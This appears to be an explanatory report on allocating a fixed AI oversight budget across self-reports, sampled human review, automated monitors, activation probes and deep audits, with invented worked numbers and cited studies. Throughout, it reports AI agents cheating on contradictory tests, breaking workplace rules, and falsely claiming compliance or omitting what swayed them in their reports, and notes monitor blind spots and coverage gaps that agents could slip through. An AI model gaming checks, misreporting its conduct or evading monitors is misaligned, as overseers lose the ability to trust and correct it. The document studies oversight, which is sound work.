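# How to divide a fixed AI oversight budget between self-reports, human review and deep audits

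## What is being divided, and between which kinds of check?

AI oversight means finding out what an AI system has done and judging whether it kept to its rules. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, running code, calling other software and sending messages, often with no person involved between the instruction and the result. The organisation that runs the agent is its deployer, whether it built the underlying model or buys access to one. Each task leaves a transcript of the instructions, the actions, the output and, where the deployer can get it, the model's reasoning text. A deployer whose agents work all day soon has far more transcripts than its staff can read, which makes oversight a budgeting problem.

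*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank that takes on new clients using AI agents, which verify identities, pull credit histories and flag compliance risks. Keeping and processing a record of every step would be impractically expensive, and the records sit with several companies that do not share them. Having another AI system watch in real time adds computing costs. When an alarm goes off, the remaining question may be whether the agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory, which only someone who knows the field can answer.

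Oversight has to be rationed even when the agents are no smarter than the people who check them. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that in the central case, people could understand any particular action if they spent long enough on it, but there are too many actions to spend that long on each. A deployer therefore needs an oversight budget per action, and its size determines how subtle a problem the deployer can detect. Some actions could be too subtle to understand with any amount of money the deployer could afford, and it then makes no difference whether the obstacle is money or understanding. The essay describes this as unlikely for early models that are not much smarter than humans.

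Some engineers would rather spend the money restricting what agents can access than monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that restrictions matter, but restrictions alone work only if someone has predicted the failure.

### The checks

The cheapest check is the self-report, which covers anything the model says about its own conduct: its reasoning text, an explanation it gives afterwards, or its answer when the deployer asks directly whether it broke a rule. Answering that question adds only a few words of output, so a deployer can collect an answer for every task. The drawback is that the evidence comes from the system being examined.

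In sampled human review, people read and judge a fraction of the transcripts. They may pick transcripts at random or by some sign of trouble, and how they pick can matter more than how many they read.

A deep audit is an expert investigation of a model or of the monitoring system around it. The experts may red-team it (attack it on purpose to see what fails), use interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), or reconstruct an incident from the records it left. An auditor can follow leads rather than review one transcript after another. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, emphasize this flexibility. They want independent evaluators to have the kind of access an employee has to a developer's systems, staff and documents, partly so that evaluators can ask for more evidence when the first batch raises new questions.

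Automated monitors, programs that score transcripts for signs of a violation, now sit between self-reports and human review. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that the monitor is now commonly a language model that reads the agent's actions, its reasoning text or both. A monitor relies on a self-report to the extent that it reads reasoning text. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads no text, only the monitored model's activations, which are its internal numerical states as it works. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists four "oversight surfaces": activations, reasoning text, the system's actions and the messages that AI systems send one another.

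Monitors cost less than people per transcript, but the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, warns that real-time monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agents, and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures. Monitors also don't usually make the final decision. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes an arrangement in which monitors flag suspicious transcripts, and human reviewers then judge the flagged activity and decide what to do about it. Sending a flagged case to a more expensive check is called escalation. A later filter may discard a transcript that the monitor flagged, so the monitor's own success rate can overstate how well the whole system works.

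### A deployment with invented numbers

Comparing these checks requires common units, which an example with an imaginary deployer can provide. Every figure that follows is invented to make the arithmetic easy and is not an estimate of how real models behave or what real audits cost.

The deployer's agents complete 100,000 tasks a month and break a rule in 1,000 of them, which are called violations. After each task the deployer asks the model whether it broke a rule. The model admits 600 of the violations and also wrongly reports breaking a rule in 990 other tasks.

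| | Violation | Clean task | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model reports a violation | 600 | 990 | 1,590 |
| Model reports nothing | 400 | 98,010 | 98,410 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all tasks that contain a violation, which here is 1,000 in 100,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of violations that a check flags. The self-reports flag 600 of the 1,000 violations, so their recall is 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean tasks that a check flags. The self-reports flag 990 of the 99,000 clean tasks, so their false-positive rate is 1%.

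Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, most of the reports are wrong. Only 600 of the 1,590, about 38%, point to a real violation. The other 990 are false alarms, because clean tasks outnumber violations by 99 to 1 and the model reports 1% of them. The share of correct reports falls as violations become rarer. If the base rate fell to 0.1% while recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the model would report 60 real violations and 999 clean tasks, and fewer than 6% of its reports would be correct.

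The deployer sees only the right-hand column of this table, which shows 1,590 reports and 98,410 cases with no report. A large part of the budget's purpose is to find out how the violations divide between those two groups. Planting known cases is a partial substitute. GovAI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic construct transcripts containing harmful actions and check whether their monitors flag them. The resulting estimate of recall is only as good as the planted cases' resemblance to real ones.

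Coverage, the share of the system's activity that a check examines, is separate from accuracy. The self-reports in the example have full coverage and 60% recall. A reviewer who reads a random 5% of transcripts and recognises every violation in them still finds only about 5% of the month's total. An overall coverage figure can mislead, since the part left out may be the dangerous part. Charnock and colleagues recount how a developer that reported monitoring more than 99.9% of its traffic failed to detect a serious incident, because the relevant monitors did not run on the tests where the incident arose.

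A human review costs $10 a transcript and a deep audit costs $40,000. Asking the model costs so little that it is counted as free in this example. The budget is $50,000 a month, or 50 cents a task, while reviewing every transcript would cost $1 million. The budget covers either 5,000 reviews or one deep audit and 1,000 reviews. Reviewers are at first assumed to make no mistakes, which overstates their accuracy.

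### Catching, measuring and discovering

The most familiar reason for checking is to catch individual violations. In AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring prevents harm by triggering an automatic safeguard or a human review when it detects worrying behaviour. A deployer with this aim should send its reviewers where violations are most concentrated. If they read all 1,590 tasks that the model reported, they would confirm 600 violations at a cost of $15,900. The same number of tasks drawn at random would yield about 16.

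Suppose instead that the bank's managers want to know whether the agents are reliable enough to be given more work. They need the base rate of violations. Reviewing the reported tasks cannot provide it, however carefully people read, because the model failed to report 400 violations. Counting the reports does not work either, because 1,590 reports in 100,000 tasks suggests a rate of 1.6% when the true rate is 1%. A random sample of 5,000 tasks would contain about 50 violations, which gives roughly the right rate. But it would leave about 950 violations undetected, so it is a poor way to catch them.

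Ye and Lyu (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, treat human checking entirely as measurement. They consider an organisation with cheap AI predictions for many analytics tasks and one shared budget for human labels. When each task's difficulty is known, their rule divides the budget based on that difficulty, the task's importance and the price of a label. The aim is to reduce error in the final estimates, and any correction of an individual bad prediction is incidental.

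Catching and measuring violations both require someone to have decided what counts as one. The budget can also pay for discovering kinds of failure that nobody was looking for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a discovery during the company's own use of a model built to work on its own for long periods. Staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed, paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited use. OpenAI concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives reasons to expect such gaps in testing generally. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and thorough testing of long tasks costs more than most deployers can afford.

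Deep audits are the obvious way to discover unexpected failures, though limited, monitored use can also reveal them, as it did at OpenAI. Audit results are hard to count, because finding a new kind of failure shows that the 1,000 was too low but doesn't raise the 600 in the table. Audits are also so expensive that, in a month with one, the remaining $10,000 would not even pay for people to read all the tasks that the model itself reported.

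### Expert hours and delay

Measuring the options in dollars makes them comparable, but for some deployers money is not the tightest limit. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied how 17 software developers oversee their agents, and found that money and computing costs mattered little in their decisions. Most of the developers worked at well-resourced technology firms, 12 of them at the same company, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks, so the finding may not carry over to a hospital or a mid-sized bank. Still, it suggests that a rich deployer can run out of something else before it runs out of money. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) identifies human attention as the scarce resource, and treats overseeing agents as a problem of allocating a finite supply of it.

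Deep audits are limited by a shortage of qualified people. Charnock and colleagues expect the burden to fall hardest on the evaluators, because few organisations can do the work and those few may have to take staff off other projects. A deployer with $40,000 to spend may therefore have to wait for an evaluator. In one early case, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing only part of one developer's monitoring. Audits also take up the developer's time, since its engineers, lawyers and security staff have to arrange and support the visit.

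*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* distinguishes low throughput, where the budget buys too few judgements, from high latency, where the judgements arrive too late. Spending more on reviewers fixes low throughput but may do little about latency if each case takes a long time to understand. In the monitoring that GovAI examines, people see an action only after the agent has carried it out, so GovAI asks companies to report the time between an attack and its detection. Holding risky actions until a reviewer approves them would avoid this delay in detection, but would leave the agents idle while they wait.

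How much a delay matters depends on the purpose of the check. A transcript read a month late is still as good as a fresh one for estimating last month's base rate, but it is too late to stop a payment. In the invented deployment, every check happens after the task is over, so catching a violation means finding it in time to repair the damage.

### What a customer cannot see

Two deployers with the same budget may be able to run different checks, depending on whether they built the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the system and observe its outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can also inspect the model's inner workings, including its activations and its weights (the numbers it learns in training), which allows stronger attacks, closer interpretation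 and retraining experiments. Outside-the-box access covers the code, data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which auditors can use to design better-targeted tests.

A developer has all of this. A customer who rents a model over the internet usually has only black-box access, which rules out activation probes and most interpretability. Even the reasoning text that such a customer can check is only a summary of a self-report. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for customers, says that the company does not expose the raw reasoning but will provide a summary on request. Anthropic tells customers that what they see is "never the raw chain of thought", and many of its models return no reasoning text unless the customer changes a setting.

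*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes one exception, a pilot assessment in which developers shared internal models and raw reasoning text with METR under agreed terms, but that arrangement was for specialist evaluators, not ordinary buyers. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can also read the activations and the full reasoning text, though not necessarily the developer's training records. For everyone else, $40,000 buys red-teaming through the interface they already use and a forensic study of their own transcripts, but nobody they hire can look inside the model unless the developer agrees.

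## What do AI companies and other deployers run today?

Companies publish little about how they check their own AI agents. The most detailed numbers come from OpenAI, which described its monitoring in March 2026 and a changed system in October. Outside the AI industry, a prescribing service in Utah has a public review schedule that starts with human review and later moves to sampling.

### OpenAI in March 2026

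OpenAI's staff use coding agents that can reach some of the company's internal systems, including code for the safeguards meant to contain the agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the automated monitor that OpenAI runs on these agents. OpenAI built it on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models. After a session ends, the monitor receives the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning text, tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes it assigns the session a category and a severity level, and people investigate the suspicious cases. An ordinary customer could not copy this arrangement exactly because they cannot see the raw reasoning text.

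The monitor processed tens of millions of agent transcripts (OpenAI calls them "trajectories") over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, reserved for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model works towards a hidden aim.

OpenAI gives the total only as "tens of millions", so we can only roughly estimate the share of cases that a person saw. If the total was 10 million, people saw about 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. If it was 50 million, they saw 1 in 50,000, or 0.002%. These estimates are also uncertain because OpenAI counted alerts in conversations and the total in trajectories, which may not be the same unit, and because people may also have read some sessions with less severe alerts. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from OpenAI's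 own red-teaming, so ordinary work produced fewer.

The share does show that a small team can keep up with the alerts from a very large deployment. A thousand alerts in five months is 200 a month, or about six or seven a day. OpenAI's agents were producing at least 2 million trajectories a month, 20 times the volume of the invented deployment. Reading all the moderate alerts would cost only $2,000 a month at the invented price of $10 a review, although a real security investigation would take longer than a $10 review.

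Readers can learn almost nothing from the share about how often the agents broke rules. If the monitor missed a violation in 1 of every 1,000 trajectories, 10 million trajectories would contain 10,000 unnoticed violations, and OpenAI's published figures would be the same. OpenAI acknowledged that, on open-ended real traffic, it could not yet confidently measure the false-negative rate, which is the proportion of real violations that the monitor fails to flag.

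OpenAI offered two pieces of indirect evidence that the monitor's recall is high. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that nobody had reported. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. GovAI has pointed out that the comparison with employees is weak evidence because employees may notice only the obvious cases. OpenAI itself said that the sabotage test is easier for the monitor than real deployments in several respects.

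Having people read a random sample of the sessions that raised no alert would be more direct. But it would take reviewers' time, and they would see some OpenAI employees' work only for the sake of measurement. OpenAI counts it as an advantage that people see only the sessions that look problematic.

The monitor may also share the blind spots of the agents it checks, since both can run on the same model. OpenAI has several monitors read each trajectory, some of them running on older models. This gives some protection, but it means paying for several readings of the same transcript.

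The alerts were useful even though their recall was unknown. In one case, OpenAI found that the wording of its standing instructions to the agent had encouraged the misbehaviour, and it rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. Reviewing one case can therefore prevent many later violations, which a count of violations caught would leave out.

### The layers OpenAI described in October

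By autumn OpenAI had layered checks for misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (layer 0), a model-based reviewer (layer 1), an investigative agent (layer 2) and automated investigation (layer 3), followed by a human response.

Layer 0 receives only the model's activations, which the probes check at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. A probe adds very little work because the model computes its activations anyway, but it produces only a score, with no explanation. A model-based reviewer, like the March monitor, has to process text, so its cost rises with the length of the transcript and the number of times the reviewer reads it.

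An investigative agent costs even more to run because it can look beyond the material it is given. It might open related logs or search other sessions for the same behaviour, and its cost depends on how many steps it takes. Automated investigation is the last layer before human review, and it presumably assembles a fuller account of the cases that are still unresolved. People then receive a small number of cases with evidence attached and decide what to do about them.

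The checks run from cheapest to most expensive because the first one has to look at every task. On the hypothetical deployer's budget of 50 cents a task, a $1 check could cover only half the tasks, even if the deployer bought nothing else. The deployer can afford a check this expensive only if a cheaper one has first narrowed down the cases, which is also how two-stage classifiers save money.

Speed is another reason to layer the checks. A probe can raise an alarm while the agent is still working, whereas the March monitor began after the session had ended. OpenAI says the layers are meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates. A slow investigation at the top is less of a problem if a fast check at the bottom has already flagged the case.

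If the later layers see only what the earlier ones pass on, they can't catch a violation that the probes miss, however good the investigators are. In the invented deployment, self-reports are the bottom layer, so the 400 violations that the model doesn't report would never reach a reviewer. A deployer can reduce this risk by sending some unflagged cases to later layers or by giving staff another way to report problems.

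OpenAI tests its monitoring with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. Recorded incidents cover only failures someone has already noticed, and simulated attacks have the same weakness as other planted cases. Audits of current traffic come closest to measuring what the monitors miss in ordinary use, provided the auditors also examine sessions that raised no alarm.

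### How much of the traffic the monitor sees

Monitoring layers can't catch problems in activity that never passes through them. In March OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its monitoring, mostly in bespoke or local setups. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher into the company. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports the researchers' estimate that 99.2% of the traffic from internal agents running Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was eligible for monitoring. The remaining 0.8% is at least eight times the share that OpenAI reported, though the two figures may not cover the same traffic.

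For agents running on OpenAI's strongest models, which a company would most want to watch, the researchers estimated that between 75% and 94% of the traffic was eligible for monitoring. If the invented deployer had the same coverage, between 6,000 and 25,000 of its 100,000 tasks each month would go unmonitored. At a base rate of 1%, these unmonitored tasks would contain 60 to 250 violations, or more if agents misbehave more often in unusual setups. Even with access to the company's internal code, the two researchers could not narrow the range further.

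When the visit began, the monitor also did not cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. The visiting researchers also found ways agents could in principle avoid the monitor. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they have not checked this.

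Monitoring coverage can fall when a company adopts a new tool or a new kind of training run, even if the monitor has not changed. A deployer that budgets only for reading transcripts will miss this. To catch it, someone has to compare the list of running agents with the list of agents that send records to the monitor, which doesn't require a model or an expert reviewer.

Monitoring also competes with other safeguards for money. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, the company contains models in sandboxes (isolated environments with restricted access) during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them. Once customers have access, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, lists fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing as separate ways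 to measure a model's behaviour, each with its own shortcomings. OpenAI gives no breakdown of its spending on them.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also monitors its internal agents after the work is done. GovAI found that the company publishes how often its monitors flag planted transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts get through the later filters and reach a person.

The monitors' recall could be much higher than that of the whole arrangement. Suppose the monitors flag 90 of 100 planted transcripts and a later filter discards 30 of those. The monitors' recall is 90%, but people see only 60 of the 100, so the whole arrangement's recall is at most 60%. GovAI concluded that outsiders could not judge the overall effectiveness of either Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring from what the companies had published. It knew of no other company that had published anything about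 monitoring its internal agents in this way, so Google DeepMind was missing from the public record at that point. Anthropic had published no counterpart to OpenAI's count of trajectories and alerts.

Both companies have published research on cheaper monitors, mostly for detecting people who misuse a model. OpenAI's internal monitoring, by contrast, is meant to catch misbehaviour by the agents themselves. Both kinds of monitoring use a program to score what passes through the model.

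*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, studies how to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The usual method is to run a second model, called a classifier, over the same text. The researchers instead reused computations that the main model had already done. A detector made by retraining only the model's final layer outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. They also tried linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations partway through the model. These performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size and needed almost no extra computation.

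The computing needed to process text grows roughly in proportion to a model's size. If a deployer spends $100,000 a month running its agents, a separate classifier a quarter the size of the agents' model would add about $25,000 to read the same text once, and one 2% of the size would add about $2,000. A probe would be about as accurate as the $2,000 classifier and add almost no cost. But a reviewer built on a large model may understand things that a small one cannot. Cunningham and colleagues found probes effective as a first stage when a more expensive method followed them.

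Probes can also become less accurate when they are deployed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for Google DeepMind's Gemini models failed to generalise to some of the changes in input that occur in real use. Existing designs generalised particularly poorly from short inputs to long ones. This is a serious limitation for monitoring agents, whose transcripts can run to many steps. A deployer that tunes a probe on short conversations and then applies it to day-long tasks may be relying on an inexpensive check that no longer works, and would need separate tests on long transcripts to find out.

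### A prescribing service in Utah

On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, describes it as a one-year programme for initial prescriptions of topical treatments, which patients apply to the skin. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, and after that they check only a weekly sample.

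A physician who has to approve a prescription can stop a bad one before the patient receives it, while one who reads the same decision a day later may do just as much work but can only correct the mistake. The weekly sample is mainly for measurement. If physicians choose it at random, they can estimate how often the system goes wrong in cases that nobody had flagged, which can't be estimated from OpenAI's count of alerts.

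The price of the service helps explain why full review doesn't last. Plans start at $4.99 a month, so one review at the hypothetical price of $10 would use up about two months of a patient's payments on the cheapest plan. A physician's time could easily cost more than $10 per review.

Reducing the checks after a fixed number of patients assumes that the early cases predict the later ones. That requires, among other things, enough early cases for errors to show up. If the AI makes a bad decision for 1 patient in 100, there is a 37% chance of seeing no bad decisions in the first 100 patients, and a less than 1% chance of seeing none in the first 500. For an error that affects 1 patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in the first 500 is still 61%. The schedule can therefore easily miss rare mistakes, which may be more dangerous than the common ones it usually exposes.

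The patients also have to stay similar. People who try a new service in its first weeks may be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology than those who come later. A skin condition that resembles acne might not appear among the first 500. Physicians would do better to keep reviewing every case of a type they had rarely seen, because more patients like the first 500 would not fill that gap.

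The AI has to stay the same too. If Nolla replaced the underlying model after the 500th patient, the early reviews would be evidence about a system it no longer used. The company could restart the full review after each significant change, but that would take more of physicians' time. Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows amendments to the company's proposal, including its safety protocol, if all the parties sign them.

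Finally, the schedule is based on the number of patients rather than elapsed time. Some harms from a prescription, such as a bad skin reaction, appear only after a patient has used the treatment for a while. If 500 patients signed up within a few days, Nolla could reach the sampling stage before anyone knew how the first group had fared. The problem would be far worse in the invented deployment, where agents complete 500 tasks in less than four hours. Under an unchanged Utah schedule, the deployer would end full review after those 500 tasks, having seen about five violations.

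Nolla faces other checks besides physician review. The agreement makes the company fully responsible for monitoring its system and forbids it to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. This gives Nolla a financial reason to review more cases than the schedule requires. State-vetted auditors can also receive de-identified patient-level data to validate the results statistically. These audits matter because Nolla otherwise supplies most of the evidence that its own service is safe. The agreement lasts 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement of the technology.

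### Published prices and effort

None of these organisations gives a price in dollars for a single check. They report computing, workload or time, which a deployer has to convert into its own costs. If a monitor runs on a rented model, the deployer can calculate its cost from the model's list price and the length of the transcripts. For human review, it needs to time its reviewers on real cases. The invented $10 would pay for ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour, which might be enough for a short task but not for a transcript of a day's work.

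The best public record of an audit's effort comes from the visit to OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two researchers spent three weeks there, interviewed about a dozen staff and wrote a 61-page report for the company. If each worked 40 hours a week, that comes to 240 hours in total. The invented price of $40,000 would pay about $167 per hour, without counting the time OpenAI employees spent answering questions and arranging access.

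In the table, "vendor" marks a figure from a company that builds or sells the system. These companies know their own costs best, but they benefit when their checks look cheap and effective.

| Check | Published price or effort | Origin of the figure | What nobody publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | None | None | The cost of collecting and sorting reports across a large deployment |
| Activation probe | Virtually no extra computing, for the accuracy of a classifier 2% of the model's size | Vendor: Anthropic researchers (Cunningham and colleagues) | The cost of building probes and retraining them for each new model |
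| Language-model monitor | Review within 30 minutes of a session's end; about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months | Vendor: OpenAI (Tarre) | Computing cost per transcript; recall on real traffic |
| Human review | Every case for 500 patients, then a weekly sample | Vendor: Nolla Health's schedule (Bruce) | Physicians' minutes and pay per case; reviewers' hours at OpenAI |
| Deep audit | Two people for three weeks, with about a dozen interviews | Outside evaluators (Rein and Kaufman) | The full cost, including the time of the developer's staff |

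## How far can a model's account of its own conduct be trusted?

The three kinds of self-report differ in when the model writes them. The model writes reasoning text, or chain of thought, while it works. It then gives an explanation in its answer, or in the short final report that an agent usually writes at the end of a job. The third kind is a report that the deployer requests afterwards, like the one in the running example, and it covers only what the deployer asks about.

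All three take little extra computation to produce, since the model writes its reasoning anyway to solve the task and the other two are short, but they can take a person a long time to read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found that the reasoning behind a single multiple-choice answer typically ran to between 4,300 and 4,800 tokens, or roughly 3,400 words. A person would need about 14 minutes to read that, and the hypothetical $10 review pays for only ten minutes of reading. Agents write far more. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks and used software to prompt them to continue whenever they stopped early. The median transcript was 169 kilobytes, which would take about two hours to read if it were ordinary prose.

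An AI reader is much cheaper. Young estimated that a language model could read the reasoning and answers in his study for $98, or about a cent a case if that covers the 10,506 cases he analysed. At that rate, the invented deployer would pay a little over $900 a month to have 100,000 short reasoning texts read. If the deployer's transcripts were as long as those in *Unfinished-Bench*, it would pay closer to $9,000 of its $50,000 budget.

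A keyword search costs almost nothing but misses many admissions. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) gave 44 versions of AI models programming tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. A keyword search found that 19% of the final reports from agents that cheated mentioned the contradiction, but the estimate rose to about 51% after a person read a sample. Many agents described the faulty test without using words such as "conflict", so a deployer relying on the search would have wrongly concluded that they hadn't reported it. This is a good reason to ask agents for a plain yes or no, which a program can count.

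Reviewers can also miss errors in a model's analysis even when they have the reference answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a jury of three language models graded other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The jury had the code, the reasoning text, the answer and the reference answer. For one model's analyses, the jury's grades matched human grades 42% of the time, while always giving the most common grade would have matched 53% of the time. Across three models' analyses, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

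### What the answer leaves out

Young tested whether models acknowledge something that swayed them. He gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, adding a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The six types of hint included a professor's opinion and an answer key obtained without authorisation. He kept the 10,506 responses, out of about 35,000, in which the model chose the hinted answer, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

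| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) | 9,222 |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) | 1,284 |
| Total | 3,450 | 7,056 | 10,506 |

In 55.4% of these cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither mentioned it. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have seen no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. When the reasoning did mention the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time.

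The share of cases with the hint in the reasoning alone ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It also varied with the type of hint. When models followed the professor, the hint appeared in both the reasoning and the answer 59% of the time, but when they used the unauthorised answer key, it appeared only in the reasoning 63% of the time. Oversight needs the opposite pattern, because using an unauthorised answer key is much closer to a violation than trusting a professor.

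Omissions can reflect brevity rather than concealment. The models that omitted the most usually answered with a single letter and no explanation. A few answers gave explanations that were worse than none. In one, DeepSeek-R1 supported the hinted answer to a medical question with a plausible mechanism that appeared nowhere in its reasoning.

The percentages are also rough. The word search counts reasoning that merely repeats the hint while restating the question as an acknowledgment, so the 88% of cases with a mention in the reasoning may include some where the model never said that the hint decided its answer. Some of the 11.8% may be cases where the model would have picked the same wrong answer without the hint, and so had no influence to acknowledge.

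### What agents report after breaking a rule

Agents' final reports are closer than exam answers to the accounts a deployer has to judge. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) used the same kind of impossible programming task as Ozer and colleagues, and compared models' reasoning with their final reports in 467 episodes of cheating. In 97% of the episodes, the model recognised in its reasoning that the test contradicted the instructions. It explained this clearly in its final report in only 30%, and disclosed it at least partly in 55%. In 22%, it stated or implied that the code followed the specification when it did not. Kimi K3 disclosed the problem at least partly in all 83 of its cheating episodes, while Gemini 3.6 Flash explained it clearly in none of its 120.

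The office tasks in *Unfinished-Bench* gave a similar result. In each task, the agent could reach its goal only by breaking a rule, such as paying an invoice without a second signature. Lee and colleagues used a language model to classify the agents' final reports after 178 violations by 12 open models. In 67 reports (38%) the agent disclosed the violation, and in 60 (34%) it falsely claimed to have complied. Most of the rest described the action without calling it a violation.

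The six models that broke the most rules disclosed 24 of their 119 violations in this sample, or 20%. The other six disclosed 43 of 59, or 73%. If that pattern holds elsewhere, self-reports are least useful for the models that break the most rules.

Compared with these results, the 60% of violations that the model admits in the running example would be somewhat high for a report that nobody specifically requested. Asking the model directly might increase that share, but these experiments did not test this.

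An update can change how often a model cheats and how often it discloses cheating. When Ozer and colleagues tested Kimi K3, their keyword search found disclosures in 67% of its final reports. For its successor, K3.1 Pro, the share was 17%, although both versions cheated in at least 90% of episodes. The search undercounts disclosure, but a drop that large is hard to explain by wording alone. Among Claude models, the rate of cheating changed. Sonnet 5 cheated in 80% of episodes, while the next four versions together cheated in one of 240. A deployer that measured its model's honesty before an update may know little about the honesty of the updated version.

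The question should also be about the task the model has just finished. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models about their typical behaviour, and in 96.4% of responses they chose the option of openly admitting mistakes when correcting them. In actual tasks they did so 22.9% of the time. Hypothetical questions predict conduct no better. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the dishonest shortcut in all 200 dilemmas, then cheated in 103 of 120 programming tasks.

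### When reasoning text is informative

If models recognise the problem in their reasoning text in 97% of cheating episodes, reading that text looks like the obvious remedy for poor final reports. Earlier work was encouraging. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a model has to write down its steps to solve a hard enough problem. They took problems that five models had solved and had another model score whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer. Average scores were between 95% and 99.9%.

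Those scores show that the text contains steps leading to the answer, but not that the steps are sound. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to grade-school maths problems often come with invalid reasoning, and more often on the harder problems. The scores also don't show what settled a decision that could have gone either way.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) tested whether a monitor reading a model's reasoning could detect when an irrelevant remark had changed the model's choice. The researchers added the remark to a request, for example that an airline had drawn criticism for its labour practices, and the monitor knew exactly which remark to look for. It detected the influence 16% of the time when the remark changed an everyday choice, such as which flight to book, and 93% of the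 time when the remark changed which software library the model used in a program. In two of the four settings, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower than when the prompt directed the model to act on the same detail. Ordinary wording in a deployer's standing instructions could reduce detection further.

The monitor detected an influence more often when the model had to work it out. For a subset of the everyday choices, Duzan and Stickland replaced the remark with a chain of facts that the model had to connect before they could sway it. The monitor's success rate rose from 12% to 51%, but it still missed about half the influences.

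Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, offer the explanation that a model may need its written reasoning to reach an answer but not to take account of one particular fact. They tested this on a thyroid diagnosis task, counting only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning.

The researchers measured a fact's influence by running each case many times with and without that fact in the patient's record. If the model gives the correct diagnosis in 50% of runs with the fact and 40% without it, then at least 10 of every 50 correct diagnoses, or 20%, depended on the fact. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning text almost never gave either as a reason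 for the diagnosis.

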